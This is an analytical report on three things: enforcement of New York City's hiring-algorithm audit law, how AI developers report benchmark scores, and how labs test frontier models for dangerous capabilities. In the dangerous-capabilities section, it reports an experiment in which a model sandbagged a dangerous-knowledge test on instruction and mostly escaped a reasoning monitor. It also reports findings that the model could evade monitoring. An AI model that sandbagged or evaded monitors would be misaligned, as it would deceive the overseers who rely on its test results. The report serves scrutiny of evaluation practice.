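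In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), researchers managed to study one vendor's records outside the New York audits, examining real decisions by its algorithms across many employers. Dunham puts the dataset at 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for about 1,700 positions.

Earlier research had reported only totals across all of a vendor's applications. The new study separated the positions and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of them. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The study defines adverse impact as a ratio that is below 0.8 and statistically significant. The significance requirement excludes many of the low ratios that small groups produce by chance.

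Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Dunham that totals can hide this. A model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that "the averages would look balanced". This is the same effect as in the pooling example, but with real applicants. The study covers only one vendor and doesn't test any employer's posted New York audit, but it makes it more plausible that a pooled audit with good ratios could hide poor ones for particular jobs.

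### Enforcement so far

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has mostly waited for complaints. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025.

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The fullest summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, which has a commercial interest in employers taking the law seriously. DLA Piper gives a similar account of the main findings.

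DCWP had checked 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. One company may account for several of these, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. It also doesn't cover employers that posted no audit, because the 32 came from researchers' lists of published audits.

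According to DLA Piper, DCWP's reviewers hadn't used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since one would expect few complaints when applicants can't see the tools and most calls are misdirected. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits, checks on whether employers audit every year, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

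DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

That reply predates the agency's current leadership. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the agency's budget and staff. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that DCWP also had a new research and analytics division and was paying attention to algorithmic decision-making. It is unclear whether these changes have led to a penalty under Local Law 144 yet, and the rule proposals WilmerHale lists concern hidden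 fees and AI chatbots. If DCWP still relies on complaints and lists of published audits, an employer that posts a flawed audit is more likely to attract its attention than one that posts nothing.

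## How AI companies report capability benchmarks

An AI company's benchmark scores can mislead readers if they are false, or if they are true but come from a flattering selection of tests. Researchers have looked for false scores from well-known models and found little sign of them. Selection is harder to check, because an outsider would need to know about unpublished results.

### Rerunning the companies' tests

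The simplest way to check a score is to run the test again. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It tested eight leading models released by 2025, each from a different developer, and compared its scores with the published ones.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
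| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed.

None of the differences between the eight published scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so only a difference of roughly 4 to 6 points or more would be significant. Six of the published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but if each were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six would be higher about 14% of the time. The average difference is only 0.7 points. This is good evidence against large exaggeration on this benchmark, though companies could still be gaining a point or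 so from favourable settings. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers raised their scores by having the model answer each question many times and counting the most common answer.

Llama 4 Maverick has the largest difference, at one standard error. Despite the controversy over Llama 4, Meta's figure for this benchmark was about right. Meta's score for a newer model, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was also close to an independent measurement. Meta reported 80.4% on MMMU Pro, which involves interpreting images, and the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 80.5%, according to VentureBeat.

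### Why other comparisons disagree more

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so nobody could compare it with another party's.

The researchers took many results from public leaderboards, so the source was often not the developer. Developers were the only source for about 15% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, and for less than 1% of results on safety benchmarks.

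In the study, about 900 combinations had several reporters, and scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of them. When the researchers looked only at groups of results in which different organizations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The second figure is probably the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, because two parties can report on the same benchmark without giving comparable scores, for instance if one publishes an overall score and the other a score for a single subject.

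Epoch AI's result is for GPQA Diamond, a fixed set of questions with short answers, which leaves an evaluator relatively little to vary. On an agentic benchmark, the evaluator also chooses the model's tools, its time limit and the software that connects it to the task. Two organizations can make different choices and both accurately report what they measured.

Readers usually can't see those choices. Reuel and colleagues found that 93.9% of results didn't state the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and 95.6% didn't state the maximum answer length. None of the agentic results included the evaluation plan or the limits on the model's work. For the 180 combinations where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none.

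Chance also explains some of the disagreement, because the 5% threshold does not account for it. If two scores each have a standard error of 2.5 points and their errors are independent, they will differ by more than 5 points about 16% of the time. On a 25-question test, where the standard error can be 10 points, the figure is about 72%. Organizations that use the same questions will disagree less often, because they share part of the error. The 51.9% also doesn't show which scores were higher, so it is not evidence that developers' scores are too high.

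Faulty test questions are another source of disagreement. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, such as missing instructions, broken software or wrong answer keys. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two popular tests of coding and computer use, and changed the ranking of models.

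The agent probably flagged some sound tasks too. When the researchers compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 with fixes the benchmark's maintainers had independently proposed, only 58% matched under a strict standard, although the maintainers' list was incomplete. Even so, a company that drops faulty tasks and a company that keeps them could publish quite different scores for equally good models. The company that drops them may have the better test, but deciding which tasks to drop gives it another choice to make after seeing its results.

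### What four developers left out of their tables

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, checked which benchmarks appeared in official material for four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. They listed seven benchmarks for coding and agentic work and seven for long inputs, where a model may have to find or use a fact in a long text. Each list therefore has 28 possible pairings of model and benchmark.

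In May 2026, the developers' main result tables included 20 of the 28 possible coding and agentic entries and none of the 28 possible long-input entries. The developers reported four long-input results elsewhere, from tests of an earlier training stage or a small stand-in model.

The researchers then ran the kind of test that was missing. They placed a school maths problem at either the end or the middle of a long input and filled the rest with other unanswered problems. They tried 50 problems in each position. At every length tested, all four models did worse when the problem was in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, for example, fell from 100% to 44% on inputs of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments).

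This weakness is substantial, but it may be fairly narrow. When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions, three of the four models lost at most 4 points. In an earlier round with five other models, moving the problem to the middle of 8,000 tokens of ordinary prose changed accuracy by at most 4 points. A model that sees a long list of unanswered problems may answer the wrong one. In that earlier round, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems.

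The count doesn't show that the developers ran these tests and hid the results. Many customers buy such models to write code or act as agents, so coding and agent tests are an obvious choice for the main table. The count also depends on which benchmarks the researchers listed, and they say that one of their seven long-input benchmarks, LongBench, doesn't control where the relevant text appears.

All four developers' tables included GPQA Diamond, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. This overlap limits how selectively a company can report, because readers will notice if it leaves out a test that all its rivals include. They are much less likely to notice if every table omits a whole type of test.

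A company may also have a good reason to drop a popular benchmark. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in its internal evaluations and gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. Wang and colleagues found that their agent had flagged both tasks without seeing OpenAI's explanation.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks compared

If companies tended to report flattering benchmarks, or tuned their models to the ones they report, models would look more capable on reported benchmarks than on unreported ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on one scale. It predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

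$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\left(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\right)$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

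The test had four steps:

1. The researchers counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it.
2. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that covered the most models.
3. They estimated each model's capability once from the reported set and once from the unreported set. Separate estimates have no common zero point, so the researchers put one benchmark in both sets to link them, then repeated the calculation with each of the other benchmarks as the link.
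4. They compared the resulting gap with the gaps they got by splitting the same benchmarks into two sets at random.

Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits often produced a gap at least this large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the linking benchmark and averaged 0.22, so the study found no statistically significant sign of tuning or strategic reporting.

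But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect. The paper gives no power calculation, although its p-values allow a rough one. If the random gaps are about normally distributed, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 units if the p-value is two-sided, or 0.16 if it is one-sided. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, the gap would then have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. At the time, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so the test could have missed an advantage big enough to reorder them.

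The design is also poorly suited to catching selection by individual companies. Suppose OpenAI published only the tests on which its model beat Google's, and Google published only the tests on which its model beat OpenAI's. Both groups of tests would count as reported, and the two companies' advantages would largely cancel out in the average. The study can only detect a tendency for models in general to do better on reported benchmarks.

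Two other factors could make the gap smaller. A company can tune a model to a benchmark without publishing a score, and the researchers deliberately left out systems heavily optimized for one benchmark. Google DeepMind funded the study and employs two of its five authors, so it has an interest in the result, although the code is public and others can rerun the test.

The same study shows how companies could choose flattering benchmarks without any tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images. Each company could publish accurate results from only the tests that suit its model, and some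 customers would find that selection useful.

### Two Meta releases from late 2026

Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes their results as state of the art on key benchmarks for personal and professional agents, memory and coding. The tests it highlights include Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which requires finished legal documents, and SWE-Marathon, which covers long-running software projects.

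In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder 44 points on the firm's Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 the same month. The 21-point gap is large, but it doesn't refute Meta's claim. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. A model can lead on a few agentic tests and still score far lower than another model on the full index. Also, the score of 44 is for Muse Wonder, not Muse Wonder Full.

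Someone who wants help with legal documents may learn more from a good legal test than from the index. But it would be unwise to infer from Meta's chosen tests that Muse Wonder was the best general-purpose model available.

Meta discusses a version of this problem. It notes that two models can have similar benchmark scores while one copes much better with unfamiliar tasks, which is why people complain of "benchmaxxing", or training for the tests. To measure this, Meta plotted scores on tasks it had targeted in the later stage of training against scores on tasks it hadn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, would predict. This comparison is useful, and outsiders couldn't have made it because only Meta knows what it trained for. But Meta chose both groups of tasks and included only its own models.

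A month later, Meta released a small, cheap model called Muse Ember. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) leads with "intelligence per dollar" and compares Ember with two similarly priced models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Meta took the index scores from Artificial Analysis, whose figures support its claim that Ember matches Haiku's best score for about a third of the cost. The same figures show how much depends on the test:

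| Measure | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 36 | 36 |
| Cost per index task | $0.14 | $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 27.2% | 34.9% |
| Coding Agent Index, each model in its maker's own software | 46 | 37 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge), share answered correctly | 21.1% | 34.7% |

Meta could cite Terminal-Bench to claim that Ember is better at coding than Haiku, and Anthropic could cite FrontierCode to claim that Haiku is better. On the knowledge test, the ranking depends on the metric. Haiku answers more questions correctly, but Ember's hallucination rate of 17.4% is half of Haiku's. Ember declines to answer 64% of the questions.

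An independent index can also mislead readers who compare scores from different versions of it. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the version of that model then on general release a score of 61. By November, Meta's own page listed Muse Spark 1.3 at 37, according to the software directory entry *Muse Ember* (TrustList, 2026), probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. The original Muse Spark had scored 52 on version 4.0 of the index in the spring, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) later listed it at 43. Comparing the old 61 with Muse Wonder's 44 would suggest that Meta's models had got much worse, whereas the November figures show an improvement from 37 to 44.

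Meta publishes some unfavourable comparisons. Its table for Muse Glimmer, a downloadable model, has 22 rows, and Qubrid counts ten in which Glimmer loses to the rivals Meta chose. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the results Meta published when it released the original Muse Spark also showed that the model didn't beat its competitors on every test. However, these results don't show how many other tests or rivals Meta considered.

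### Benchmarks that companies build or fund

If a company's benchmark becomes popular, that company decides what its rivals' models are tested on. It may choose subjects that suit its own model, and it sees the questions before its rivals do. Funding a benchmark can bring similar advantages, which is why critics objected when OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was disclosed late.

A company that builds a test doesn't necessarily gain an advantage from it. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than its general capability predicted. Companies also have legitimate reasons to build tests, since they are often the first to notice that existing ones have become too easy or contain errors.

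How a benchmark's builder selects questions can matter more than who wrote them. Suppose that two equally good models, A and B, each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, that their mistakes are independent, and that each model gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated. If the builder keeps only the questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. If the builder keeps every question that at least one of them missed, both score about 44%.

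A test's subject matter can favour a model's builder even if the builder chooses every question in good faith. In the 2025 data from Ho and colleagues, Google's models were relatively strong on images, so a test that relied heavily on vision would probably have helped Google.

The builder also decides how to score repeated tries. If a model must be right on all five tries, one with an independent 97% chance of success on each try will solve only 86% of the questions. If one success in five tries is enough, a model with a 50% chance on each try will score 97%, compared with 3% under the stricter rule. A company that uses a model to process invoices needs it to be right every time, whereas an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

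## How AI companies test for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a new model, the largest AI companies test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers or do other serious harm. Each company follows a safety framework it wrote itself. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The three frameworks involve roughly the same steps, and the company makes the final choice at nearly every one.

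### From naming a hazard to releasing a model

The company first identifies the hazards. Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which its model could give attackers meaningful help, drawing on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Its current framework covers misuse, such as weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and risks from automated AI research and misaligned models, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

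The company then picks the tests. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work because it believes hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things a novice would lack. Outside organizations supplied or helped build three of the four sets, but OpenAI decided to use them and rewrote one.

The company also sets the thresholds, usually at two levels. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or could do the whole job without people. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds similarly separate known weapons from novel ones. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, with an alert threshold below them. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as reporting that the model reached the alert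 threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Companies can change these thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

Finally, the company *decides on safeguards and release*. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections although the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports a decision against general release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a third option, in which the public gets a model with strict safeguards and approved organizations can apply for the same model with looser ones.

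### How an accurate result can understate the danger

The simplest way to get a low score is weak elicitation, such as giving the model one try when an attacker could make many. OpenAI warns that its own results are a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more capability.

Some of OpenAI's tests are strict in this respect. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program. Counting the best attempt would make a model look better on a leaderboard, but here it makes the model look more dangerous. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI thinks the model's knowledge of old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score.

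A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it did so in the real tests. However, OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

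Testing only the safeguarded version can also produce a low score, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, argues that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards, and finds that most report only one of the two. The first test shows what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work.

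OpenAI's biology results show how much the scoring of refusals can matter. OpenAI published each score twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as correct.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published laboratory methods) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
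| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished methods) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.3%, which is below the threshold. Counting its 16 refusals as correct raises the score to 54, or 90%, which is above the threshold. This adjustment is deliberately pessimistic, but excluding the refusals would still put Astra above the threshold, with 38 out of 44, or 86%. A company could publish only the 63.3% without making a false statement.

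Another solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for several of its biology tests. An earlier version may lack abilities that the final model gained later. The card is inconsistent about which version was tested, since its summary of findings states that all the evaluations used the final one.

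*The tasks* may be too easy to show an improvement or too remote from the real danger. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of the first problem. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio, the same as its earlier o1 model, using a format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's use of the easier one is no sign of bad faith. OpenAI used the harder format for Astra.

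A test's relevance to the real danger is harder to judge. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level asks a model to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells, and another asks how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI acknowledges that these are only proxies for designing a dangerous pathogen. A model that fails a simpler version of a task probably can't do the harder one, but only if both tasks need the same skills.

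*A threshold set too high* can make a worrying score count as reassuring. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that could be assembled into a dangerous virus while evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The result counts as even "low concern" only if the model meets all five criteria for all ten viruses. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one virus. A model that met them for nine would also have fallen below the threshold, although an attacker needs only one virus. Anthropic doubts that the automatic grading shows whether a design would work, plans to drop the test, and treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities despite this result. But a reader who saw only that the model was below the threshold would learn very little.

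Two companies can also set different thresholds for the same test. SecureBio's expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the virology test, which Anthropic uses as its benchmark for notable performance. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score that a fifth of the experts exceeded. A model scoring 25% would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Both companies' latest models score well above 50%, so the difference no longer matters for them.

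### When the tests can no longer rule danger out

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can't distinguish between them. When a test for dangerous capabilities is saturated, a company can also no longer point to a low score as evidence of safety.

In one Anthropic test, a model plans and runs a simulated online influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

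Both reasons are sensible, since simulated people may be easier to influence than real ones. But Anthropic had chosen both the test and the threshold. If a low score counts as evidence of safety and a high score counts as inconclusive, no score can count as evidence of danger.

In biology, Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's benchmarks on the virology questions and on two longer tasks about obtaining a pathogen. Anthropic can't say with full confidence that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but it applies the safeguards for them as a precaution. For CB-2, the more serious level, Anthropic also runs two automated design tests, but it mostly cites expert judgements for its conclusion. It found that the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only experts would catch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same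 conclusion based on similar weaknesses.

Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how much it helped, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0. With such a small panel, choosing different experts could easily change the overall result.

Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research depends even more on its own staff. The company judges that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing its researchers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research among its main findings. Outsiders would find either claim hard to check without internal data.

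This reliance on judgement is partly deliberate. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Judgement can also make a company more cautious. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It later decided that the model had reached that level.

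Retiring saturated tests can make a model look less dangerous when its capabilities haven't changed. OpenAI is considering dropping the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they are saturated. Astra was above the threshold on three of the four biology tests, but without those two it would be above the threshold on one of two. The choice of replacements therefore matters as much as the decision to retire a test.

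### What an uplift trial compares

An uplift trial measures what people can do with the model, so it tests for dangerous capabilities more directly than a set of exam questions does. Its result depends heavily on the *control arm*, the group of participants who work without the new model.

Suppose that participants write a plan for a difficult laboratory task and graders score each plan from 0 to 1. People using the new model average 0.60, people with only the internet average 0.25, and people using an earlier model average 0.48. The uplift is then one of two ratios:

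$$\frac{0.60}{0.25}=2.4\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.60}{0.48}=1.25$$

The first ratio measures how much the model helps compared with having no AI model, and the second measures how much it adds to what the earlier model already offered. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of uplift studies that compares a model with "status quo tools" such as internet search. By 2026, the status quo arguably included other AI models, so the definition could support either control arm.

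The second ratio is the right one if anyone can download the earlier model, because withholding the new one then prevents only the increase from 0.48 to 0.60. The first ratio is more informative if the earlier model is available only with safeguards, or if the company could withdraw it.

A company that always compares each model with the last can miss a large cumulative change. Four successive uplifts of 1.25, for example, amount to a total uplift of 2.44. Using the earlier-model arm as the baseline also limits the uplift a test can measure. No plan can score above 1, and the baseline score is 0.48, so the uplift can't exceed 1/0.48, or about 2.1. A model could therefore never cross a threshold of 2.5, however capable it was. With the internet-only arm as the baseline, the maximum is 4.

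Small trials can also make uplift look doubtful. If each group has ten people and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.1 for the first ratio and from about 0.9 to 1.7 for the second. The company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant improvement over the earlier model. It would need about 44 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.12 gap.

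In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much its models helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. According to its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company couldn't rule out, based on this trial and other tests, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold then called ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with the corresponding safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues consider such trials valuable but caution that they may be less so if outsiders can't examine the methods.

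For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group ran an exercise comparing specialists in plant disease with general microbiologists. Five biologists with PhDs, two specialists and three generalists, each teamed up with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks crops. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

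The exercise compared generalists with specialists, and both groups had the model. It tested whether the model lets a generalist match a specialist, which is close to the question behind the CB-2 threshold. Without a control group that had no AI, it couldn't measure how much the model helped either group. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test this.

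Five teams are also too few to settle the question. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. Anthropic interprets the results as showing that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. That interpretation suggests greater danger, and Anthropic published it alongside its conclusion that the model falls short of CB-2.

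Companies' broader claims about uplift also imply a comparison. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A trial whose control group had only internet access couldn't establish this, because the user might find the same help in a rival's model.

### What the companies disclose

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in August 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, which cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the company's interpretation of the results. It measures how well a company describes a test, so a company could do well by fully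 describing a poor test.

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared three reports from that spring with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its laboratory tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

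The companies left out different things. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Judged by the best example of each practice in any of the reports, the companies fully met eight of 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven. No report gave an example question, fully described elicitation, or stated which specific results would have shown its conclusions to be wrong.

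Google DeepMind gave no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it only with earlier Gemini models. That comparison showed some improvement but not how capable the model was. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test.

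All three of the study's authors helped create STREAM, so they had reason to favour their own criteria. But they had two people assess most tests independently and invited the companies to object. They also chose companies that were among the most open, so the average developer probably disclosed less. OpenAI's card for Astra, published a year later, gives the number of questions, a human baseline and a threshold for each of the four biology tests in the table above.

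### Why developers want to choose their own tests

Developers have good reasons to choose at least some of the tests. They know how they trained a model, can produce a helpful-only version, and can examine records of its work that outsiders don't have. In one protein test, OpenAI found that some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name containing "single_true". An outsider who saw only the final scores would have missed this.

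Developers' knowledge is a reason to involve them, but they can contribute it without having sole control of the testing. They can give outside testers the records and a helpful-only version of the model, and they can point out faults in a test without deciding whether its result counts.

Companies have more reason for secrecy when a test involves weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. But secrecy can't explain all the gaps in the 2025 reports. If Google DeepMind could safely publish confidence intervals for the virology test, OpenAI and Anthropic presumably could too.

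Tests also have to change quickly. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. This reduced the risk that the model had remembered the answers. A slow committee might still have been using the old version.

A company that can replace its tests quickly can also drop one whose results are inconvenient. OpenAI handled this fairly well when it replaced two of its tests for the Critical level in biology. It was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and it published the results of the old tests one last time. Astra scored below the threshold on both old tests and on all four current ones, so the switch didn't change the conclusion. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The results would be more convincing if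 OpenAI publicly fixed those thresholds before testing.

### How much outside testers decide

Outside testers now have a real role at the leading companies, and some use their own tests. SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's Astra with safeguards, as well as a helpful-only version with the safety filters off. It recorded its highest virology score so far and the first answer to get full marks on both criteria of a test of evading DNA screening, though its experts doubted that the answer would be practical. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. OpenAI published both sets of findings, though they were unfavorable.

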